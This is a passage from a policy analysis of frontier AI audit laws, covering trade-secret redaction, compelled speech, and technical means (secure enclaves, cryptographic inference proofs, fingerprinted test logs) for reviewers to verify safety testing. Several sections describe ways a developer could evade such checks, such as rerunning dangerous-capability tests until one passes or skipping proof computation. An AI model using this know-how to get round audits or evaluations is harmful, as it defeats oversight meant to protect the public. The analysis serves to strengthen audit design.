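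A licensing scheme might give the government more power to compel disclosure. The release license that the MONITOR Act would require looks more like Monsanto's pesticide registration than the ordinary right to sell cigarettes, so Congress could try to make disclosure a condition of the license. Illinois would have a harder time making that argument because it gives developers nothing comparable in return. But a judge who followed Torruella might not accept a license alone as justification, since Monsanto had also received years of exclusive use of its data.

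### Compelled speech

A company that has to publish a report may have a First Amendment objection even if the report contains no trade secrets. In xAI's challenge to AB 2013, this was the stronger claim. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed, but that was not enough to suspend the law. PPC Land reports that he distinguished between reporting to the government and speaking directly to the public. A law that compels speech to the public normally faces the strictest review, unless the speech is commercial. He thought AB 2013 probably concerned commercial speech because the disclosures help people choose between products, so he applied an intermediate test.

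Courts are more lenient toward required disclosures that are "purely factual" and uncontroversial. This leniency should cover a finding that a developer released a model before finishing a required test. A reviewer's opinion that the developer's safeguards are inadequate is easier to dispute, and the developer may object to having to post it on its own website.

A recent climate case suggests that the difference could matter. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes how businesses challenged two California laws as compelled speech. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure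 Requirements*. An assessment of catastrophic AI risk is more like a forecast of climate risk than a measurement of emissions. Legislators could lower the legal risk by requiring the company to publish only facts and having the state publish the auditor's opinions.

### The European position

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) protects companies against theft and misuse of their secrets, but it does not let them refuse when EU or national rules require them to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest. Disclosure that such rules require or allow is lawful under the Directive. A European law could therefore order a developer to show its secrets to a compliance reviewer without conflicting with the Directive, though it would still have to respect fundamental rights and be proportionate.

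Article 9 of the Directive protects trade secrets during court proceedings over their misuse. Judges can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing, and everyone involved must keep the secret. The article does not cover regulators, contrary to Gauci's reading in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, so a regulator needs confidentiality rules from some other law.

European courts also use "confidentiality rings", which limit sensitive evidence to a small, named group. In a dispute between two AI companies, the ring might include each side's outside lawyers and one technical expert but exclude the engineers who build competing models. In cases under the Directive, the ring must include at least one individual from each party. This protects the right to a fair hearing but lets someone from the rival company see the evidence. Gauci points to *RegioJet*, a competition case in which the EU's highest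 court accepted that national courts could use restricted access and confidentiality rings when ordering companies to disclose evidence.

The same court has limited how far companies can judge their own secrecy claims. In February 2025, it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain an automated decision to the person affected. Gauci reads the ruling to mean that a company cannot use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse, and that an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. The ruling concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, so it doesn't directly settle what an AI regulator can demand. But it makes it harder for a developer to argue that labelling a document a trade secret is enough to justify withholding it.

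### Do redaction rights today limit disclosure tomorrow?

In 2025, Hattingh warned that state AI bills could constrain later legislatures. If a law lets developers redact any trade secret, however important to public safety, they may invest in reliance on that protection. If a state later wants to publish some of those secrets, developers could claim that it is violating their reasonable expectations. Hattingh therefore proposes adding an exception now for information that the public needs to understand catastrophic risks.

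*Philip Morris* supports the warning because the court in that case based an expectation of secrecy on general legal tradition. If AI laws always protected trade secrets for ten years, a developer could cite a stronger tradition than xAI can today.

*Monsanto* is less favorable to the argument. The EPA had accepted Monsanto's data and promised to protect it, whereas a right to redact lets a developer withhold information under the current law. The justices also let Congress change the terms for later submissions. If Illinois receives confidential audit papers in 2028 and repeals their protection in 2030, the 2028 papers may remain protected, but developers would submit their 2031 papers knowing the new rule. AI developers would also find it hard to say that they never expected stricter disclosure, because lawmakers propose new duties every few months and some developers themselves warn of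 catastrophe.

Many AI secrets also lose their value quickly. A training method that gives a developer an advantage in 2027 may be common knowledge by 2030, and publishing it then would take little or nothing from the developer. Forced disclosure is a more serious problem for secrets that stay valuable, such as a large private dataset.

Removing the right to redact now would carry its own legal risk. AB 2013 contains no trade-secret exception, and a developer sued before it took effect. Writing about that lawsuit in 2026, Hattingh himself thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act were more secure, partly because they exempt trade secrets. His narrower exception for safety information would be easier to defend than a general duty to publish, but developers could still challenge it immediately.

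A less burdensome precaution would be to state in the law that permission to redact is not a promise about future rules, and that the legislature will reconsider it on a fixed date. Developers would then have notice before they invested, which would weaken any argument that they had relied on permanent secrecy. The clause would not defeat every claim, because, as Torruella stressed in *Philip Morris*, a state cannot abolish a property right merely by announcing that it will. It would leave today's redactions in place.

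## How reviewers can see secrets without spreading them

An Illinois auditor can read what a developer redacts from its public documents, along with anything else the audit reasonably requires. But the Illinois General Assembly let developers limit this reading to their own premises, restrict notes, copying and removal, and impose confidentiality terms. These restrictions can protect trade secrets, security, public safety and "confidential business information". Confidential business information alone is not a ground for redacting a published document, so a developer can restrict an auditor's handling of some information that it could not redact.

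### When security rules weaken a review

The Act does not say how strict these rules may be. A developer that showed the auditor its files for only one afternoon would probably breach its duty to grant access, but ordinary restrictions can also make an audit less likely to find violations. Suppose 1% of a company's filter records break its rules, and an auditor has 20 hours in a reading room. At three minutes a record, the auditor can check 400 and has a 98% chance of finding at least one violation. If the auditor has to write out details by hand because copying is banned, and each record takes six minutes, the auditor can check only 200 and the chance falls to 87%.

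A ban on removing notes makes it harder for a regulator to recheck the work later, because the auditor's papers stay with the company under review. The Act requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but it sets no such rule for the auditor's notes. One remedy is to keep the notes in a sealed file on the developer's premises. The auditor computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter, and takes away only the hash. If an official later opens the file and computes the same hash, nobody has edited it.

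The audit report must describe its methods and the nature of the information reviewed, and the auditor can use that description to disclose limits on its access. For each important finding, the auditor should record whether it saw originals, extracts or a summary, who chose them, and any refused requests. A general statement that security rules applied would be of little use. Without revealing any secrets, the auditor could write, "We chose 200 of the 4,000 records at random and read them, but could not copy them."

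Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. They cite financial auditing standards, under which an auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. That is a sensible model for Illinois because it doesn't require the auditor to guess what the missing file contained. They also want an independent mediator to settle access disputes quickly. The Illinois Act provides no mediator, so a developer could use up much of a short audit arguing over access.

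### Procedures from other industries

A developer can begin by vetting reviewers, as defense contractors vet staff who will handle classified work. Homewood and colleagues suggest checks like those companies run when hiring. They warn that a reviewer could exploit a weakness found during a review, and cite the theft of Capital One's customer data, which they attribute to an Amazon insider. US prosecutors described a former Amazon engineer who had used her own tool to scan for badly configured accounts, so the case is a poor example. The risk is still real, and vetting reduces it. But a developer with an unlimited right to reject reviewers could reject the toughest ones, so it should have to give a reason for each rejection.

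The next safeguard is a non-disclosure agreement, which companies routinely sign before they show their books to a possible buyer. It should specify what the reviewer may examine, how the reviewer may use and store the information, and what happens after a breach. Brundage and colleagues would back it with professional sanctions as well as contractual liability. The agreement also needs an exception that lets the reviewer report violations and describe the limits of the review. Without one, the reviewer could be unable to answer critics of the review, as ORCAA was after it audited HireVue's hiring software.

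The most sensitive documents can stay in a reading room. In American patent lawsuits, software companies often let the other side's expert read source code only on a computer with no internet connection, and limit how many pages the expert may print. Homewood and colleagues suggest adding escorts and a system for checking documents in and out. An escort should be able to check that nobody photographs a page, but not to read the reviewer's notes.

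Hospitals log who opens each patient's record, and a developer can similarly log what a reviewer reads. If a secret leaks, the log narrows the list of suspects. But a company that watches the log in real time can see which release worries the reviewer and prepare its staff for the interviews. To prevent this, a security officer who has no part in answering the audit could hold the log and keep it from the managers under review until the report is finished.

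Splitting access to secrets among reviewers limits the damage any one person can do. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members can see a rival's prices or plans but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. In an AI review, two of eight reviewers might read descriptions of unfixed gaps in a weapons filter, and neither would work on a competing developer's audit. But reviewers who each see only part of the evidence may miss a problem. One might know that a test failed on May 3, while another knows that an executive approved the release on May 4. The lead auditor therefore needs to know the date and result of each sensitive finding, even without the technical details.

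### Technical methods

All these procedures rely on people to keep the secrets they have seen. Some technical methods let a reviewer get an answer without seeing the secret.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access to a model's internals | The reviewer's tests and the developer's own copy of the model | Test results, and whatever the reviewer sees on the screen | The reviewer's discretion, and the developer's word that this is the right model |
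| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights, test questions and code | Results that both sides agreed to release | The chip makers, the cloud company and the software in the enclave |
| Language model in an enclave | Private records, and questions that both sides have signed | A limited answer, such as yes or no | The same parties and software, plus the language model's judgment |
| Cryptographic proof | A prompt, and weights that stay with the developer | A response, and a proof that a particular model produced it | The mathematics and the software that carries it out |

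#### Supervised access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model prompts and receive minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internals and get comprehensive information, which might suit a model much more capable than its predecessors. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that many evaluators already work directly with weights for certain high-stakes tests, though usually only if they have close ties to the developer. Direct access takes staff time on both sides, and the developer may see the reviewer's tests and, deliberately or by accident, train later models on them. It is more useful for adequacy reviews than for compliance reviews.

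#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a certificate containing a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. The developer and the reviewer each check this certificate before they send in anything secret.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial of this method at Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied prompts that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety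 Institute used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and only five rows of test data.

Developers and evaluators may also want to hide some of their code from each other. Software can check that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google found it too hard to rewrite all of its code for the trial using only those operations, so AVERI accepted that some of it would stay closed to inspection.

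Google's own role was a larger weakness. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against them. In this trial, Google ran the cloud, owned the model under test, and signed and verified the certificates. Trask and colleagues, who took part in the trial, acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. An audit required by law should use a cloud and a verification service that the developer does not control.

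The computing overhead is less than 5%, a figure Trask and colleagues take from the chip maker NVIDIA. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The trial used a single chip, but the largest models need many chips working together, which nobody in the project has tried yet.

Enclaves can also fail. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) lists several published attacks on the hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Andrew Miller, 2026) describes a campaign to plant fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watch for anyone who used them. Afterwards, the reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. The disconnection does not show that anyone broke the hardware, but a customer of such a provider still has to check how prompts reach the enclave and what software runs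 inside it.

#### A language model as the reader

A reviewer who wants to know whether staff discussed skipping a test might have to search a million internal messages, many of them private or commercially sensitive. A language model running inside an enclave could read them instead. The developer and the reviewer would first sign a plan that specifies the model, its instructions, the question and the form of the answer. If the enclave can release only one yes-or-no answer a week, it releases at most 52 bits a year, less than it takes to store seven letters of text.

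The model can make mistakes, and the developer may be able to cause them. Both sides need to inspect the model, so it would normally be publicly downloadable. The developer could then test wording on its own copy until it found some that caused an error. Choosing at random among several models when the search begins would make this harder. The developer also needs a way to challenge a false alarm, for instance by submitting more context for the enclave to check.

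A correct "no" covers only the messages that went into the enclave, so the reviewer would have to return regularly to confirm that it still receives everything it should. Working prototypes exist, but only for simple demonstrations, and nobody determined to cheat has tested them. The computing should take little effort compared with agreeing on the plan. For now, a reviewer could use this method to decide where to look, but should not rely on it for a finding of compliance.

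#### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, nobody has to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of its model. The developer can then attach a proof to a response showing that the committed model produced it, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, called FlashProve.

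FlashProve works on a model with about 400 billion parameters and hides the weights. But each proof normally checks only one token (a word or part of a word) that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). Proving also takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system needs to process the same text (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Still, progress has been fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one proof with an older system, on a model with only 7 billion parameters.

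Cost is already a minor obstacle for some tests. Solberg's own system, Sable, can prove a request of 4,096 tokens to a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents, so proofs for a test with 10,000 such requests would cost about $640. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them, or two tests' worth, would reveal a secret model's weights.

A harder problem is that both systems prove the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. In Sable's main test, the modified model and the original chose different next tokens about 14% of the time. For FlashProve, they differed 7% to 9% of the time on two sets of text. Unless customers also use the modified version, the proof concerns a model that the company did not release. Song's system is meant to prove what a company actually runs by checking random samples of the computation. But at its default settings, a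 developer could skip almost half of the work in some parts and still pass the check.

### Checking that staff tested the released model

A developer's framework requires a test of biological-weapons knowledge before every release. The developer reports that it ran the test on May 3 and released the model on May 20. The reviewer has to confirm this without learning the model's architecture or the test questions, which belong to a government laboratory.

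The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights file. The laboratory does the same for its questions and grading code, after adding a long random number so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents. When the test runs, the computer records these fingerprints with the settings, the time and the score, signs the record and sends it to a log outside the company that nobody can edit. On release day, the company's servers record the fingerprint of the weights they load, and the reviewer compares this record with the one in the log. The records show the score and the dates, but nobody can work back from a fingerprint to the architecture or the questions.

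| What the reviewer wants to know | Do fingerprints and signed logs settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did staff test the same weights that the company released? | Yes, if the fingerprints match and the reviewer can trust the computers that made them |
| Did anyone change the questions beforehand? | Yes |
| Did the test come before the release? | Yes, because the outside log shows when the record arrived |
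| Did the test really run? | Only if an enclave signed the record |
| Did the released product have the same instructions and filters? | Only if the records cover those too |
| Was this the company's first attempt? | Only if the log includes every attempt |
| Was the test hard enough, and did the model do its best? | No |

A signature made with the company's own key proves only that the company vouches for the record. Song makes the same objection to signed receipts in general, since they come from the party whose honesty is in question. An enclave's signature is stronger evidence because the chip makes it. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that works this way and records the result in a public log, with fingerprints of the model, the test code and the data. A user can later get a certificate that a reply came from the tested model. Their enclave had no graphics chip, so it could run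 only a small, compressed model. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The hardware in Google's trial should remove most of that cost difference.

The company would have to serve its customers from enclaves for users to get such certificates. Miller reports that OpenAI is testing a service of this kind. Until these services are common, the reviewer can pick servers at random and watch an employee compute the fingerprint on each one. The sample should include every route to the model.

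A mismatch does not prove that the company cheated, because developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which changes the file's fingerprint. An enclave can do the compression and certify that the compressed file came from the original. The reviewer must still ask whether one version's test results apply to the other. In the prototype, a compressed model answered 51% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version. A company that tested only the compressed version could underestimate what the full model can do.

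The same weights can also behave differently with different instructions or filters. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public certificate policy names the approved model, supporting software and system prompt (the model's standing instructions). The test record should name the same items, along with any tools the model could use.

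The company might also have run the test several times and reported the best result. If a model has a 30% chance of scoring below the danger threshold on any one attempt, it has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of doing so at least once in five attempts. To prevent this, the laboratory could release the key to its questions separately for each attempt and count the attempts itself.

Someone has to read the questions to judge whether they were good, because a fingerprint cannot show that. A split team suits this task. One biologist whom the laboratory trusts could read the questions in its offices, compare them with what the framework requires, and tell the other reviewers only whether the test was suitable and why.

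### What reviewers can examine safely now

A contract, a reading room and a small vetted team already allow reviewers to examine most of the evidence for a compliance review, including approvals, minutes, test results, samples of filter logs and staff interviews. A developer can add fingerprints and outside time records at little cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit lasting several months at the second of their four assurance levels would cost $1 million or more, which is a small expense for a company with revenue above $500 million.

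Descriptions of unfixed gaps in safeguards need more care. Two or three reviewers can read them on site, and the company can fix the gaps before the report comes out.

Reviewers can now test small models privately in enclaves, though they should insist on independent checks of the certificates. For the largest models, they still have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions. Trask and colleagues point out that even an honest developer can accidentally include the questions in later training data. The safest course is therefore to write new questions for each review.

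Showing how a company trained a model, or that it has no hidden models, needs much more research. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops proofs about training and tests them on models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could prove a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training, but the full design is still a proposal. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought audits that could detect most concealment might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon. They expected such audits to cost several million dollars a year.

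Methods that already work are also underused. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. An Illinois developer could close part of this gap by starting to send fingerprints of its models and test records to an outside log before 2028, since nobody can create a trustworthy time record after the event.

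## What the regulator and the public are told

An Illinois auditor delivers the signed report to the developer, which then decides what the state and the public will read. The Illinois General Assembly gave developers 30 days from receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on their websites, and to send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Because the deadline runs from receipt, a long exchange of drafts before the auditor signs could postpone publication.

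The developer also writes the summary. If the auditor found that the developer substantially complied but skipped an important test, the developer may be tempted to lead with the compliance and mention the skipped test only deep in the report. The ban on misleading statements about compliance limits this, because a summary that hid a material deviation would probably violate it.

The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. The Act sets no standard for these descriptions. A developer might satisfy it by writing "We removed the number of daily users, which we do not disclose to competitors", but might also satisfy it by writing "We removed commercially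 sensitive information", from which a reader learns almost nothing about what is missing.

The developer must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. If the phrase refers to the model the auditor examined, a developer that withdraws that model in 2031 can destroy the report in 2036. If it refers to any frontier model, the developer must keep every audit report until five years after it stops deploying frontier models altogether. The developer must keep redacted passages from other documents, such as the framework, for five years.

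Because the redaction rules are in Section 10, the auditor must also test compliance with them, using unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The 2029 auditor can therefore check whether the developer redacted the 2028 report properly. But a wrongly hidden finding could stay hidden for a year, and the developer could hire the same auditor again.

### The gap in the Illinois Act

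State officials receive the same redacted report as the public. They can also request access to the report, but that access is "subject to the redactions permitted" for published documents. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, although it gives the state no clear right to obtain them.

The bill's history partly explains this. The May draft from the Illinois General Assembly gave officials a nearly complete report but did not clearly exempt it from public-records requests, so developers could reasonably have worried that a journalist would request the state's copy. The final Act exempts the copy and also lets developers redact it, though either measure alone would have solved the problem.

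An attorney general who wanted the full report could argue that the Act already provides it. Redactions must be "necessary" to protect a secret, and hiding a training method from an official is hardly necessary if the official's copy is exempt from disclosure. The right to request access would also be nearly pointless if it produced only the document the developer had already sent. The developer would reply that legislators considered almost complete access in May and rejected it, and probably has the better argument because the final text refers directly to the redaction rules.

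The restriction is hard to justify as policy. Under the Act, the emergency agency already receives developers' summaries of the risks of internal use, which officials may show only to staff with a specific need to know. If the state can be trusted with a summary of what an unreleased model might do, it is odd to withhold an auditor's paragraph about a missed test.

### Can the attorney general get the full report another way?

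The attorney general could probably obtain the documents, but only after opening an investigation or filing a lawsuit. The Act itself gives the attorney general no power to demand documents before suing, but it preserves rights and remedies under existing law, two of which could help.

The attorney general could sue for a penalty under the Act and then ask for the unredacted report as evidence. A court could order the company to produce it and limit who may read it. But the attorney general needs grounds to sue before seeing the redacted passages, which might contain those grounds. If the redacted report lists material deviations, that would often be enough. If the company blacked out most of them, the report might not be enough, but the attorney general could then sue over the redactions, because failing to publish a compliant document is itself a violation.

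Illinois's consumer fraud law lets the attorney general demand records and testimony before suing when a business appears to have deceived the public. If a developer had advertised that it tested every safeguard and the redacted report suggested otherwise, the attorney general could plausibly use that power to get the full report. No court has decided whether the power extends that far, and a developer could challenge the demand. The emergency agency, which may have more technical interest in the report, can't sue under the Act and would depend on the attorney general to share it.

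Employees could also reveal the redacted information. The Act protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they give the attorney general or the agency information that they reasonably believe shows a violation. The clause meant to exempt these reports from public-records requests appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to employee reports made under Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Legislators should correct this before 2028, because employees are less likely to report a violation if they think the report might become public.

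### The FRONTIER Act and the European Union

The FRONTIER Act, in the text that reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has different rules for its two kinds of review.

The rules for the yearly compliance audit mostly match those in Illinois, including the 30-day deadline. One provision gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the U.S. attorney general access to the redacted report on request. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Read together, the two provisions give the Under Secretary the whole audit report and the U.S. attorney general only the redacted one.

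The bill specifically exempts the IVO assessments from public-records requests, but not the compliance audits. Federal law's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information would probably protect most of what a developer had redacted, but the developer would have to rely on the department, and perhaps a court, to apply it correctly. Illinois, by contrast, has a clear exemption but no clear right to the document.

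The IVO sends each adequacy assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. The Under Secretary and the U.S. attorney general can also request the unredacted report and its supporting materials, which the developer and the IVO must both keep for at least five years. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

Officials who think a redaction in an IVO report is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it. State attorneys general who have opted in to receive reports can do the same. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide and may read the full text in private. The bill does not specify what happens after a decision against the developer. But the developer must publish a properly redacted copy, so leaving an improper redaction in place could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

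In the European Union, companies that follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give the European Commission's AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it. They normally provide a full report on each model by the time they release it, with only the redactions that national security laws require. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive. Companies publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

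The EU's general law on access to documents lets the Commission withhold a document if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Illinois exemption has no such public-interest exception.

The reviewer can see unredacted evidence in all three American schemes. The other recipients get much less uniform treatment:

| Scheme | Regulator | Attorney general | Public | Protection of full copies from records requests |
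|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Redacted report | Redacted report; probably the full one through an investigation or lawsuit | Summary and redacted report | Specific exemption |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Full report | Redacted report | Summary and redacted report | General federal exemption only |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Full report, and supporting materials on request | Full report and supporting materials on request | Summary and redacted report | Specific exemption |
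| EU code of practice | The company's full framework and model reports | No equivalent role | Summaries where needed | Confidentiality rules and an exception for commercial interests, subject to the public interest |

The IVO scheme handles trade secrets best of the four because the regulator can read everything, the secrets stay out of public records, and someone can overrule a bad redaction. Illinois could copy all three features without revealing any more trade secrets to the public.

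### Hattingh's two remedies

Hattingh, writing about the state bills of 2025, proposed two changes that would also improve the Illinois Act. One would limit what a developer may keep secret, and the other would let the state check whether the developer has respected that limit.

Under one proposal, a developer could not redact information as a trade secret if its disclosure was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or the developer's protocols for managing them. The developer could still redact the information on other grounds, such as public safety. Legislators could add specific rules, for instance that model weights always stay secret and that developers must describe their safety-testing techniques well enough for outsiders to judge them.

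Hattingh expects the burden to be small. Unless officials challenged a redaction, the exception would matter only when the developer itself concluded that the public needed the secret, that no other wording would do, and that no other ground for redaction applied. The exception has precedents outside AI. California excludes certain health and safety data from trade-secret protection, and Pennsylvania can require disclosure of health, safety and environmental information about storage tanks even if it is a trade secret.

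The weakness of this remedy is that the developer is the first to judge whether a vaguer statement informs the public well enough, and a company that wants to keep a fact secret will nearly always decide that it does.

The second remedy deals with that in four steps:

1. The developer sends the attorney general its proposed redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The attorney general compares them with the legal standard.
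3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or propose another way to give the public the information.
4. The developer publishes the resulting version.

Legislators could make the attorney general's review compulsory or optional, assign it to an independent body, or decide how much the developer must prove. Hattingh considers the public-interest exception more important, partly because it could weaken later takings claims.

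Few of an auditor's findings are trade secrets, so a developer that applied the existing rules honestly would have to publish most of them. Illinois mainly lacks a quick way to deal with a developer that doesn't. For compliance audits, fixing that should probably take priority over creating an exception to trade-secret protection. The exception becomes important in the smaller number of cases where a fact is both a genuine secret and necessary for understanding the danger.

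### How other fields settle secrecy claims

Governments have run procedures like this for decades. Under the federal chemical right-to-know law of 1986, a company that wants to withhold the identity of a hazardous chemical must still disclose its general class and give the Environmental Protection Agency the actual name and a justification. Anyone may petition the agency to review the claim, and the law set a $25,000 penalty for a frivolous one. An AI law could include both public petitions and penalties for frivolous claims. Researchers and journalists may notice a suspicious redaction before a busy official does, and a penalty would give companies a reason to consider whether a redaction is justified.

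Fracking rules vary by state, and Hattingh notes that several let the state challenge a company's trade-secrecy claim. The Wyoming dispute over chemical names went to the state's supreme court. The disadvantage of relying on litigation is that a court can take years, and by then an AI model may be out of use.

Illinois has a more detailed procedure for its environmental records. Under the Illinois Administrative Code, a company claims protection in a letter to the state agency, which must keep the document secret until it has made a final decision and the time to appeal has run out. The code's *State Agency Request for Justification of Claims* allows the agency to demand a justification when it receives the document or at any later time, but the agency must explain in writing why it is asking.

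The *Deadline for State Agency Trade Secret Determination* gives the agency 45 days to decide a trade secret claim after it receives a complete justification. The company may waive this deadline. Because the document stays secret until the agency decides, a company with a weak claim has good reason to waive the deadline, so an AI version of the rule should allow an extension only if the state wants one.

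The section on *Public Access to Information Related to Article* lets members of the public read the claim letter and a copy of the document without the disputed parts. *Title 35* also requires anyone filing a document with claimed secrets at the Pollution Control Board to file it on paper, which makes it harder for a clerk to post the wrong file online.

These rules don't apply to the AI audits, but they show that Illinois officials already receive genuine secrets, protect them and decide disputes about them. A workable version for audits would keep the 30-day publication deadline for undisputed material, give the state the full text at the same time, and allow 45 days to resolve disputes over the rest. Readers would have the main findings after a month and, if the state ruled against the developer, the disputed ones a few weeks later.

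### The developers' case for broad redaction

Developers have a serious argument for being allowed to redact generously. An official can later restore a wrongly redacted sentence, but nobody can undo a wrongful publication. A company with 30 days to go through a long technical report can reasonably remove doubtful passages first and reconsider them afterwards.

Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In June, the company had proposed a federal law under which developers would publish summaries of their test results and have an independent evaluator review them, according to Quartz (2026). Dividing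 the work this way makes sense if the evaluators are free to publish.

In September, Amodei said that Anthropic's embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

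Watching the evaluators might prevent a leak, but it would also discourage staff from speaking openly. The ban on working at two companies addresses the same fear with fewer drawbacks. Neither measure requires control over publication. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. This overlap is the strongest reason to have someone other than the company settle those arguments.

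Under Amodei's terms, which are more limited than critics sometimes suggest, Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable, Krywko reports. Chiodo replied that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because a report shouldn't explain how to get past a weapons filter. Edwards made a better objection, that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

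Amodei's promise not to hide unfavorable findings is valuable, and Illinois should put it into law. But his terms allow companies to redact "proprietary" information, which is broader than "trade secret" and can cover nearly anything a company knows about itself. They also allow redaction for legal privilege, which is not a separate ground in Illinois, so a company that had its lawyers write the internal account of a missed test could try to withhold that account. If a passage is both proprietary and embarrassing, a company can have two motives for redacting it, and the rule against hiding unfavorable findings does little unless somebody else can read the passage.

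### An example with a skipped test

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer released a model without running a test its framework required, and writes six sentences about it in the audit report. The table shows the most reasonable way to handle each sentence in the public version.

| Sentence in the report | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act audit | Amodei's terms | Illinois Act with Hattingh's exception |
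|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Staff released the model on May 20 without testing its biological-weapons filter." | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| "The release manager skipped the test in order to launch before a competitor." | Publish | Publish | Arguably proprietary | Publish |
| A description of a new method for training the filter | Redact | Redact | Redact | Redact |
| "When staff ran the test on June 9, the filter missed 38% of dangerous requests." | Publish, at least once the filter is fixed | Arguably redact | Publish, at least once the filter is fixed | Publish, at least once the filter is fixed |
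| A description of the wording that got past the filter | Redact until the filter is fixed | Redact | Redact | Redact until the filter is fixed |
| "Customers sent the model 4 million requests between those dates." | Redact if the figure is a trade secret | Redact if the figure is a trade secret | Redact | Publish, perhaps as a range |

The FRONTIER Act treats the 38% figure differently because the bill also lets developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". That phrase could cover almost any fact about a safeguard, including how badly it worked. Illinois allows redaction on narrower grounds. A developer there could claim that publishing the figure would encourage attackers, but it would have a month to fix the filter before publishing, and the claim would be weak after that.

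A reader of the honestly redacted Illinois version would have nearly everything needed to judge compliance. The reader would learn that the company broke its framework and why, that the filter went untested for 20 days, and that the filter later failed more than a third of the test. The reader would also learn that the report described a training method, a way around the filter and a usage figure.

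However, the reader could not estimate the harm without the usage figure. If one request in 100,000 sought help with a biological weapon, 4 million requests would include 40 such attempts, and the filter would have missed about 15 of them. With only 40,000 requests, the expected number of misses would be 0.15. A rival could learn something about the developer's business from the exact figure, but a range of "between 1 and 10 million" would reveal much less and still show that the lapse was serious. Hattingh's exception would push the developer toward that kind of compromise.

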